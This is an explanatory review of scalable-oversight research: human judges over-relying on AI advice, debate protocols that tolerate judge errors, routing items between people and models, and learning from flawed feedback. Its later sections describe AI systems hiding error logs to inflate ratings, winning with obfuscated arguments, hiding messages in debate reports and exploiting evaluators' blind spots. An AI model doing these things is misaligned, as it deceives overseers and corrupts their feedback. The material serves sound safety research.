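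The second experiment is the one in which freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. The list made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% with the list and 74% without it. For the answers GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions would point a layperson in the right direction. Many participants also took it as support for GPT-4's answer when they found no evidence against it. One wrote that nothing had disputed the answer, so it must be correct.

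The preprint adds that confidence in wrong answers rose even among people who earned $15 for each right answer. In the same preprint, ten people researched the same questions without seeing AI output and scored 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment. The group is tiny and the researchers did not select it at random from the same pool, but its results give no sign that seeing GPT-4's answer helped.

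### Hearing both sides

The arguments for both answers in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment were a minimal version of debate. Earlier studies had found benefits from fuller versions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had people judge debates about hard reading-comprehension questions. Accuracy was as high as 88%, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Khan's team compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, judges agreed with the adviser more often when it was a stronger model, and their accuracy fell.

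Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate also works when judges already hold strong views. They asked 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block airborne germs less effectively than surgical masks. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds. In others, one copy argued for an assigned side, which was correct about half the time. Judges gave an answer before and after each session.

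| Judges | Debate: accuracy before and after | Single adviser: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

Judges with mainstream beliefs were 15 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

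The two groups were almost equally accurate at the start, so the sceptics were not simply the judges whose first answers were wrong. Cases where a judge's first answer was wrong are more informative about shared errors. Debate corrected 62% of wrong answers held with low confidence, 50% of those held with moderate confidence and 33% of those held with high confidence. The single adviser corrected 54%, 47% and 42%, and none of these differences is significant. Debate was clearly better at protecting right answers. Of those held with high confidence, 13% became wrong after debate and 27% after the single adviser. In this experiment, debate mainly prevented new errors, and two thirds of confidently held errors remained.

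A single adviser is also easy to beat when it is wrong half the time. From the results that Rahman and colleagues give for each type of session, judges ended up right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. If judges reacted in the same way to an adviser that was right a share p of the time, their accuracy would be

37% + 47% × p

This reaches debate's 70% when p is about 0.7. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, so an equally accurate adviser arguing for whichever answer it preferred might do slightly better than debate. Judges who knew it was usually right would probably trust it more, which would change both percentages. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method beat a frontier model giving its own preferred answer.

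Besides average accuracy, it matters how much judges' accuracy would fall if the system became misleading. With a single adviser, accuracy depends heavily on the adviser's honesty, which training on approval may reduce without anyone noticing. Accuracy should fall less with a debate, because one side always argues for the right answer, provided that one of the two options is right.

### What to show judges, and when

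An overseer using AI help has to decide whether judges should form their own view before seeing it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which requiring a decision before showing advice could reduce over-reliance. The experiments on AI oversight described here do not test this. In Recchia and colleagues' and Rahman and colleagues' experiments, every participant gave an answer first, so there was no group without that step for comparison. Answering first did not prevent over-reliance, but it may have reduced it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* lists judging first as a candidate for future tests.

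Collecting a judge's verdict before the advice is useful even if it doesn't improve the final verdict. Like verdicts recorded before a discussion, it preserves dissent that might otherwise disappear. It also lets an overseer calculate q₀ before and after the advice, on items with known answers or on planted errors, and find out whether the help is stopping judges from making corrections they would have made without it.

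Whether to show one side or both depends on how much the overseer trusts the adviser. Rahman and colleagues' results support showing both when the adviser may be arguing for a falsehood. If the adviser is usually right and nobody has trained it to win approval, there is only weak evidence that showing a second side improves average accuracy.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested an earlier version of the candidate answers on items where the AI model was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers with explanations raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17 points where the model's suggestions were right and by five points where they were wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Debaters have an incentive to make a strong case for their answers, but a model listing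 alternatives to its preferred answer has no such incentive to argue for them. That might explain why two-sided argument has looked better than lists of candidates, but none of these experiments compared them directly.

The best-supported approach is to show judges the material behind an answer but not the answer itself. Jain and colleagues asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and tested ten kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. People relied too much on the fact-checker when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. Showing only its search results and selected quotations helped people when the fact-checker was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. This result comes from sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence, and quotations can still mislead judges if the system selecting them omits important ones.

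Hiding the model's confidence while showing its answer is probably not enough to keep raters from adopting its errors. The raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers repeated many of its errors, though they saw neither its confidence nor which answer it preferred. The reasons that came with the answers may have revealed its preference.

The best form of help can also change as judges gain experience. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters improved with practice until the search results and quotations no longer helped them, and the forms of help that steered them more strongly made them worse. A result from raters' first session may not last, so an overseer has to measure the effect again once they know the task.

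### Sending each item to people or to the model

An overseer can let the model decide some items and people decide the others, instead of giving judges help on every item. Usually, people get the items on which the model is unsure. Jain and colleagues measured confidence by running their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and taking the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict. They had reliable answers for 1,918 sentences.

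| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with confidence of 62% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| People on the 280, fact-checker on the rest | 89.3% | 71.3% |

When the people judging the uncertain sentences also saw search results and quotations, accuracy on the whole set rose to 91.3%. This is one of the few demonstrations that people can improve on an AI system more accurate than they are. The researchers chose the 62% threshold partly because it gave some of the best results on this set, so the gain from routing might be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

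Routing has worked less well on tasks other than fact-checking. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points worse than using the people or the model alone, whichever was better. On factual questions, the best rule for combining people with Sonnet reached 86.2%, compared with about 81% for either alone, but Gemini scored 89.2% by itself. Methods that read confidence from a smaller model's internal states did not consistently beat the better single source either.

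Sending a model's low-confidence answers to people works when the model is unsure of the answers it gets wrong. Sonnet's stated confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.73, and Gemini's with a score of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule based on the consistency of a model's answers misses any error the model repeats on every run. In 39 cases where people had correctly refused an unsafe robot task, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer on every run, so this rule kept Sonnet's answer and lost all 39 corrections.

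Helping judges before routing can make routing less accurate on items that the model got wrong. On those items, routing to people who had seen Sonnet's candidate answers was 7.2 points less accurate than routing to people who had not. For Gemini's subtasks the loss was 1.7 points, which may be due to chance. The help had already removed some of the disagreement that routing depends on.

Even in Jain and colleagues' successful case, many of the fact-checker's errors never reached a person. It was wrong on about 236 sentences. About 111 of those were among the 280 it was unsure of, which went to people, and the other 125 or so were among the 1,638 it decided alone. An overseer can look for such errors by also sending people a random sample of the confident answers, without showing them the model's verdict. A sample of 100 would contain about eight errors here. People would catch only the errors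 they don't make themselves, and the overseer would still need experts or another source of ground truth to settle disagreements between people and the model.

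## Debate rules that tolerate a limited share of wrong judgements

Helping judges can reduce their errors but will not remove all of them. Some theorists have therefore looked for debate rules under which the correct side still wins when judges are wrong on a small share of questions, even if nobody knows which ones.

### A shortcut through a tree of arguments

Suppose a claim is too complicated for anyone to judge directly, but it depends on ten simpler claims, each of which depends on ten even simpler ones, and so on. After four levels, there are 10,000 claims simple enough for a person to judge. An overseer with unlimited time could have people judge all of them and then work back up, level by level, to a verdict on the original claim.

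Recursive debate follows a single path through this tree. One AI system, usually called Alice, defends the claim by setting out the ten claims that support it. Her opponent, Bob, picks the one he thinks is false. They repeat this process with the claim he picked, and after four rounds they reach a question for a person, whose answer settles the debate. If Bob always recognises a false claim, he can trace a false conclusion down to a question that exposes it.

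*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of debate called cross-examination, in which Alice writes down every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a computation built from s simple logic gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million gates. Twenty of these bits give the location Bob chose, and the judge uses the other three to check it. The result assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who makes no mistakes.

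With ideal debaters, a debate reaches the same verdict as if people had answered every question in the tree. In an online comment, Irving therefore treats whether the full evaluation would be safe and whether trained debaters would reproduce it as separate questions. Systematic human error can make the full evaluation wrong, and a debate that reproduces it perfectly will then reach the same wrong verdict. If a claim is accepted only when all 10,000 answers support it, one mistaken answer is enough to defeat it.

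### Rare errors in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, which Irving published in May 2025, models the people who answer the questions as a function:

H: X → ΔY

X is the set of possible questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. H takes a question and returns one of these distributions, for example 70% "yes" and 30% "no".

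Earlier debate theory handled noise in human answers but not systematic error. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates a 2024 protocol in which the judge settles a dispute by sampling many human answers. The protocol assumes that the answers are independent, even when the question is the same. Sampling then gives a good estimate of how often people say "yes", but the protocol has no separate notion of whether that answer is correct.

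Irving adds an assumption about how often people are wrong:

H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions x drawn from μ

We can count a judgement as wrong when the most common human answer is wrong. Nobody has to know which judgements are wrong. If overseers do know that people misjudge some type of question, they can handle it separately, for example by not asking it. Irving wants an assumption that is plausible in advance, that experiments can test and that theorists can build a protocol on. The assumption that only a limited share of judgements are wrong applies whatever causes the errors.

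In the model, a judge's answer depends only on the question. If a persuasive argument changes how judges answer, the argument has to count as part of the question, and the error rate has to hold for questions that include such arguments.

### Letting Bob rewrite answers

Irving's rule gives Bob a limited power to overrule the judges:

1. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false.
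2. Bob chooses a set of questions to reject. Formally, he chooses a classifier R: X → {0,1}, where R(x) = 1 means that he rejects question x. The set can have a weight of at most ε, so a question drawn from μ has at most that chance of being in it.
3. Alice and Bob debate as usual. If they reach a question outside the set, the human answer stands.
4. If they reach a question inside the set, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

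Alice has no such power. If the assumption about H holds, Bob's power is enough to defeat any false claim that would win only because of judges' errors. The questions that judges get wrong have a combined weight of at most ε, so Bob can replace the judges' answers to exactly those questions with the right ones. Every answer that could decide the debate is then correct, and the false claim loses. Bob must know where the errors are, which the idealised game allows because it gives both debaters unlimited ability.

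True claims become harder to defend, because Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives every set of answers Bob might replace.

For example, suppose ε is 1% and Alice has five arguments for a claim, any one of which would establish it. Each argument rests on a single question with a weight of 0.4%. Bob can reject two of these questions, for a total of 0.8%, but a third would bring the total to 1.2%, above the 1% limit. The table shows how the rule applies in several cases.

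| Claim | Alice's arguments | Judges' errors | What Bob does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Five, on separate questions | None | Overturns two | Alice wins with three left |
| True | Five, on separate questions | Wrong on two | Overturns two more | Alice wins with one left |
| True | Four, on separate questions | Wrong on two | Overturns the other two | Alice loses, wrongly |
| True | Five, all resting on one question | None | Overturns that one | Alice loses, wrongly |
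| False | Five, on separate questions | Wrong on two | Corrects both | Alice loses, rightly |
| False | Five, on separate questions | Wrong on three | Corrects two | Alice wins, wrongly |

In the last case, the errors have a combined weight of 1.2%, so the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies. The third case shows that Alice's arguments for a true claim must withstand both judges' errors and Bob's rewriting, which can together affect questions with a weight of up to 2ε rather than just ε.

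Whether arguments rest on different questions matters more than how many there are. Fifty arguments that all depend on one question are as easy to defeat as a single argument. Counting them separately is the same mistake as counting ten studies of one dataset as ten independent findings, but the debate rules penalise it automatically.

An overseer could also hold a second debate, in which Alice argues that the claim is false. If the assumption holds and Bob plays perfectly, Alice can't win both debates, because one of the two claims is false. If she loses both, neither side has a strong enough case, and the overseer should treat the question as unsettled. If she wins both, either judges are wrong more often than the overseer assumed or Bob has failed to find their errors. Winning only one is weaker evidence than it looks, since the false claim can also be the only one to win when the assumption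 fails.

### Fixing the rejected questions in advance

Bob has to choose his set before the debate begins. A debate may reach only one question, which is a tiny share of all possible questions. If Bob could wait to see which one came up, he could reject it without exceeding ε and win every time.

He can't write the set down, however, because it would have to include a decision on every possible question. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob instead:

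1. The overseer gives the debaters the original question.
2. The overseer saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, in the state he is in at that moment.
3. To find out whether a question is in the set, the overseer asks Cliff whether he rejects it. Cliff returns to his saved state after every answer, so he can't adapt to what has already come up.
4. The overseer draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
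5. Alice and Bob hold the debate, and Bob can rewrite the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

Alice and Bob both continue from the point at which the overseer saved Cliff, so they can anticipate Cliff's decisions. This matters for Alice in the example above. If she had to commit to one argument before Bob chose his set, he could reject the question it rested on. Because he chooses first, she can pick an argument that his set doesn't rule out.

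Checking Cliff needs no human answers, so the sample can be large. In a sample of 100,000 questions, a copy that rejects 1% of questions will reject about 1,000, give or take about 30. One that rejects 1.1% will reject about 1,100, which is enough to tell them apart. But the overseer must be able to draw questions from μ, so they must first decide whether μ is the natural distribution or the one that trained debaters induce.

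Cliff has to work out too much in advance, and this problem is unsolved. Before Alice argues anything, he must be ready to decide which questions judges get wrong anywhere in the tree. Irving considers building the set of these questions gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but doesn't know how, because different branches can depend on the same human question.

Suppose Bob divides his 1% allowance equally between two branches, and both rely on a question with a weight of 0.4%. If rejecting the question counts against his allowance in both branches, Bob uses 0.8% out of his 1% on a question that should use only 0.4%. If it counts in only one, Bob's decisions in each branch have to take account of the other, even though the debate goes down only one. The saved copy was meant to keep those decisions consistent.

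### The halting-problem objection

Each question in the worked example carries an unrealistically large share of μ's weight. If μ spreads its weight evenly over ten million questions, an ε of 1% lets Bob reject 100,000 of them. The tree at the start of this section ends in only 10,000 questions, so he could reject all of them with 10% of his allowance.

The computer engineer Wei Dai made a similar objection in the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He replaced the human judges with an imaginary device that can always determine whether a computer program will eventually stop (the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can solve in every case). Alice and Bob debate whether a particular program stops, and μ gives equal weight to all programs. Only a tiny fraction of programs have any bearing on this one, so Bob can reject all of those. Alice can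 then win only if she can prove her answer without the device.

Dai presented this as an analogy and said he was unsure how relevant it was. He also asked whether Bob can choose his set after seeing the original question. The saved-copy protocol's steps imply that he can, since the overseer gives the debaters the question before saving Cliff. Irving's reply answered Dai's separate question about how to choose ε and didn't address the halting problem.

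The rule remains safe despite this objection, because Alice would lose debates about false claims as well as true ones, but a rule that rejects nearly every claim is useless. One solution is to measure ε over only the questions that bear on the claim under debate. Bob could then reject only 100 of the 10,000 questions in the tree, so a claim with broad support could survive. This requires a much stronger assumption about people. They would have to be right on 99% of the questions behind each claim, including claims about subjects they understand badly, instead of on 99% of questions overall.

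In *How to Avoid Debate*, which UK AISI supported, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use a measure of this kind. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the answers it relies on change. Their protocols need only one AI system. In one version, the system makes a cryptographic commitment to a complete list of the questions and the answers people would give, so that it can't change the list later. It also proves that the list leads to the result it reported. People then answer a random sample of the questions.

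If the result is wrong and the computation is 1%-robust, the system must have misreported more than 1% of the answers. A check of 200 questions has at most a 13% chance of missing all the misreported answers, and repeating the procedure lowers the risk further.

This protects against a system that lies about what people would say, but not against people who are wrong. Enough robustness could cover both. If a result can withstand changes to 2% of the answers, it still holds when people are wrong on 1% and the system misreports another 1%. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But if judges share an error on a question, rephrasing it or asking more of them would produce the same wrong answer.

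*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also allows for human mistakes in a protocol with a single AI system. The protocol's guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Users have to supply a limit on both rates for each round, so someone must first have measured human error in that setting.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

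Irving's guarantee is weaker for real debaters because their ability is limited. Bob can correct judges' errors only if he can recognise them and describe them compactly enough for Cliff to apply the description. Irving's intuition was that something useful would still hold for limited debaters, but he wasn't confident. There is some hope because Alice also has to find an error before she can deliberately exploit it. But training can lead her to exploit an error unknowingly, and Bob may not notice it either.

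Limited ability also causes another failure, the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Irving recounted her work in a June 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Barnes ran debates at OpenAI in which people argued about the answers to physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. She found and fixed several flaws in the rules, but could not fix another. A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, although neither debater knew where. The honest debater could only say that there must be a mistake, and the dishonest one could reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out.

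In this case, the judge might recognise the flaw immediately if someone pointed it out, but Bob can't find it. With a shared human error, Bob may find the flaw and point it out, and the judge still approves the answer. Letting Bob rewrite answers addresses the problem of shared errors, but it doesn't help when he can't find the flaw, because he doesn't know which answer to rewrite.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice still splits her claim into smaller claims, but Bob now estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Alice therefore has to find a fault in Bob's estimates, whereas in ordinary debate Bob has to find one in her argument.

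Suppose Alice's argument needs 100 claims to be true, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can give each claim a probability of 99%, which leaves plenty of doubt about whether all 100 are true. Alice can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, so Bob wins without finding the flaw.

The drawback is that Alice would also lose with a sound argument of the same form if Bob could plausibly give each claim 99%. To be sure of winning, she needs a *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of the claims behind it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability only so that true claims can win. Without it, an honest Bob can still defeat false claims on average, with effort comparable to Alice's. (A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.)

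The two debaters also need similar abilities. In another comment, Irving says that such a guarantee depends on Bob knowing what Alice knows, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against.

Prover–estimator debate doesn't protect against shared human errors, because it treats the final human answer as the truth. If judges reliably get a question wrong, the estimator does better by predicting their mistake than by giving an accurate probability. But stability and Irving's rule both reject arguments that depend on a small part of the evidence. Irving said in 2025 that his team would look at whether the two approaches could work together.

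### How much error a debate can absorb

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) is a theory paper that gives a better idea of which arguments are too fragile. Under its rules, Bob can object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in the claims it rests on. If he is right, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one of those claims at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that claim. Bob doesn't need to know which claims are false, as he would in ordinary debate.

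For example, suppose people would accept a statistical assumption if most published papers on the subject supported it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the assumption is unsupported, at most half of the papers really support it, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she cited as support. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of picking a misdescribed paper from the ones she cited. If she says instead that 50 out of 99 papers support it, misdescribing a single paper could change the result, and Bob's chance may be only one in 50.

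Li and colleagues measure this fragility with a number ρ, the argument's fractional block sensitivity. It is 4 in the two-thirds case, 50 in the 50-out-of-99 case, and q for an argument that needs all q of its claims to be true. They show that a limit on ρ is equivalent to the stability requirement in prover–estimator debate, but their protocol gives stronger guarantees. Honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to each question instead of to the average.

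If every claim in a tree with d levels has a sensitivity of at most ρ, Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ in each run of the debate. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. Running the debate 191 times, with one human answer per run, gives him a 95% chance of catching the false claim at least once. If each claim rests on 99 others, the whole tree ends in 970,299 questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

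Like the earlier work, this approach treats human answers as correct by definition. But the same bound can be used to calculate how much human error such a debate can tolerate. Let δ be the chance that a single run ends on a question that judges get wrong. An honest Alice then loses at most a share δ of runs. A dishonest Alice has given false answers to at least 1/64 of the questions that Bob might reach, weighted by how likely he is to reach them. Judges may wrongly accept some of those answers, so she loses at least 1/64 − δ of runs.

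An overseer can be sure of telling an honest Alice from a dishonest one only if δ is less than half of 1/64, or about 0.8%. It also has to look at how often Alice loses, because an honest Alice will lose some runs too. If δ is 0.5%, an honest Alice loses at most 0.5% of runs and a dishonest one loses at least 1.06%. If δ is 1%, an honest Alice might lose more often than a dishonest one.

The limit falls quickly as debates get deeper.

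| Levels in the tree | Chance of catching a false claim in one run (ρ = 4) | Largest δ that is certain to be tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

These are worst-case figures, and judges' errors would do less damage if they were unrelated to Alice's false claims. But Alice chooses how to split each claim, and training rewards splits that lead to questions judges get wrong. So even when every step looks well supported, a deep debate may need judges who are almost never wrong about the questions it reaches. A shallower debate tolerates more error but requires people to answer harder questions.

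### From theory to trained systems

These results describe what idealised debaters would do, and there is little evidence about whether training produces such debaters. In the same interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that when current AI models argue back and forth, their accuracy declines after a couple of turns, whereas people can exchange dozens or hundreds of points. Experiments with today's models therefore provide little evidence about protocols that depend on long debates. He also said, a year after the first version of prover–estimator debate, that obfuscated arguments still had no good solution. There appear to be no published experiments on Bob's power to rewrite answers.

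Irving has since left UK AISI and co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to study scalable oversight through theory and experiments. It hopes to prove that methods such as debate become safe with enough training and data, under assumptions about how training works. It isn't trying to prove this for neural networks, so someone would still have to check how closely real training matches the assumptions.

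Even a successful proof would probably allow a small share of failures. UK AISI's research agenda points out that standard learning theory treats these failures as randomly distributed, but that an advanced AI system might be able to choose where they occur. A system that fails on one question in a thousand is much more dangerous if it can choose to fail on the questions that matter most.

Rules that protect the verdict also don't protect judges from every kind of influence. Holland and colleagues show that debaters can often choose between several ways of winning, and can use that choice for other purposes. In their model, a debater has to report a series of probabilities accurately enough to avoid losing, but it can shift each report slightly to convey something about an unrelated question. The amount it conveys can grow with every round. They propose checking for small shifts that persist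 over several rounds, which makes the shifts harder to get away with but gives the judge more work. Without such a check, a debate could end in the right verdict and still influence how the judge answers later questions.

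## Modelling human error and training on imperfect feedback

Debate rules are meant to keep judges' errors from deciding the outcome. An overseer can instead accept verdicts that contain errors and deal with them afterwards in one of two ways. The overseer can work out how judges err and correct for it, or train a system on the flawed verdicts and hope that it learns the task instead of the mistakes.

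### Correcting for a known error rate

An overseer who knows how often judges err can easily correct their average approval rate for those errors. Suppose a test with planted errors shows that judges approve 90% of sound answers and 40% of flawed ones, and they then approve 60% of a new batch. If s is the share of sound answers in the batch, 0.9s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.6, so 40% of the answers are sound.

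The correction depends on accurate approval rates. If training has since made flaws harder to spot, so that judges now approve half of the flawed answers, the same 60% approval means that only 25% of the answers are sound. The correction also doesn't show which answers are sound, and a reward signal has to score each answer. Scoring them correctly takes a model of why judges approve what they do, which is hard to infer from their verdicts.

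### The same choices fit opposite values

Suppose a rater compares a confident answer (A) with a cautious one (B) and picks A 80% of the time. Reward models usually assume that the probability of this choice is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[V(A) − V(B)]))

V(A) and V(B) are the values the rater places on the confident answer and the cautious answer, and β measures how closely the rater's choices follow those values. The 80% figure only determines the product β[V(A) − V(B)], which is ln 4, or about 1.39. The rater could value the confident answer more and usually choose the answer they value more (β = 1), or value the cautious answer more and usually choose the one they value less (β = −1). Comparing more pairs of answers can't distinguish these cases, because reversing the sign of β and of every value leaves all the predictions unchanged.

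Developers normally assume that β is positive. This is reasonable for most questions, but wrong for exactly those where most judges prefer the worse answer.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this result. It models a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two, even if it does so by ignoring the reward function. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more data can't solve the problem.

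Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. If a planner and a reward function explain someone's behaviour, reversing the sign of both explains it equally well, and the reversed pair is about as simple. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, for example that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. A sensible explanation has to include a lot of detail about human irrationality, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail makes it more complex than the absurd ones, though they present this as a conjecture.

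Their poker example shows that both explanations can be plausible. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and believe from the odds that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest.

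To get further, an observer has to make assumptions about what people want or how they reason that behaviour alone can't establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People make them about each other all the time, and often agree about who is making a mistake. For factual questions, the most useful one is probably that judges err on questions without known answers much as they do on similar questions with known answers. Testers can check this on new questions as experts settle them, but they have no such check for questions of value, such as Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

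### Modelling what judges believe

Another useful assumption is that judges want the right things but are mistaken about what the system did. Raters who approved of the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball were right to value grasping, but they mistakenly believed the hand was holding the ball. If the developers had known this, they could have treated the approval as support for grasping rather than for hovering in front of the camera.

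*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for judges who see only part of what happens. In one example, a user asks an AI assistant to install software and sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so an empty log could mean that it didn't try the installation or that it hid a failure.

An example with invented values shows how hiding errors can raise an AI system's score. Suppose the user values an untouched system at 0, a failure with a visible error at −5 and a hidden failure at −6. A user who thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure gives it an expected value of −0.6. Hiding the error raises the score of a failure from −5 to −0.6 while making the actual outcome worse. This no longer works if the user thinks the chance is at least 5/6, or about 83%.

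More suspicion can cause a different problem. A user who assumes the assistant skipped any step missing from the log will reward long logs that they would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that when standard RLHF favors another policy over the truly best one, that policy shows at least one of these failures, provided that what happened fully determines what the judge sees.

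Developers who know the user's beliefs can sometimes infer true values from the user's feedback. If they know about the 10% and know that an untouched system is worth 0, they can divide −0.6 by 0.1 to recover the true value of a hidden failure, −6. But other values may remain ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the user thinks the two cases equally likely and values the log at 6, the developers know only that the two values average 6. Both might be worth 6, or success with errors hidden might be worth 106 and ordinary success −94. A system trained on the second pair of values would learn to hide errors, even though the developers had modelled the user's beliefs correctly.

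Lang and colleagues tested the approach in four small simulations with an artificial judge whose beliefs they knew. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three of the four. The researchers attribute one of these successes to luck, because the judge's feedback left the answer ambiguous. In the fourth simulation, the system still learned to hide errors. They also prove that when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small mistakes in the model of the judge's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values.

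Evaluators don't form beliefs about every detail of what a system did, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an evaluator's beliefs as a short list of features the evaluator thinks an answer has. It assumes that the score is the sum of those features' values. The table simplifies one of the paper's examples and uses invented scores.

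| Program | Actual features | Features the evaluator sees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valid, simple | Valid, simple | 4 |
| 2 | Valid, has a security hole | Valid | 3 |
| 3 | Valid, has a security hole | Valid, has a security hole | −2 |

Standard training would treat the score of 3 as correct and learn that the security hole in program 2 does not lower its value. Suppose instead that the developers know what the evaluator saw. They can then infer from program 2 that validity is worth 3, and from program 1 that simplicity is worth 1. These two scores give no information about the value of a security hole. Program 3's score of −2 is 5 less than the value of validity alone, so a security hole is worth −5. The developers can then correct the score of program 2 to 3 − 5 = −2, even though the evaluator never noticed its security hole.

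The surprisingly popular rule requires a few judges to notice the flaw in the answer under review, but here it is enough for judges to notice the same kind of flaw in some other answer. If they never recognise that kind of flaw in any answer, their scores contain no information about how bad it is.

Finding out what evaluators believed is difficult. Lang and Forré suggest using an AI model's internal representation of an answer as the list of features. A second version of the model would represent the answer as the evaluator understands it. Developers would fit a scoring rule to the second version's features and the evaluators' scores, then apply that rule to the first version's features. To create the second version, they might tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a copy from earlier in its training. Lang and Forré call this step the most speculative part of the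 proposal. An instruction might change what the model writes without changing how it represents the answer internally, and an earlier, less capable copy may have blind spots that people don't share. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the proposal.

A good model of judges' beliefs also describes which flaws they miss. This makes it dangerous if the system in training can use it, because the system would then have the information it needs to exploit the judges' errors deliberately.

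### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

An overseer could also train a system on the flawed verdicts without correcting them. This might work because a capable system has already learned a lot about the task, and the verdicts may only need to indicate which task to do.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an experiment called weak-to-strong generalisation to test this. A small model learns a task and labels new examples, making many mistakes. A larger model, the student, trains on those labels, and researchers compare its answers with the correct ones. The small model stands in for human judges, and the student for an AI system that knows more than they do.

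They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which compares the student with its weak supervisor and with a copy of the student trained on correct labels:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 60%. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

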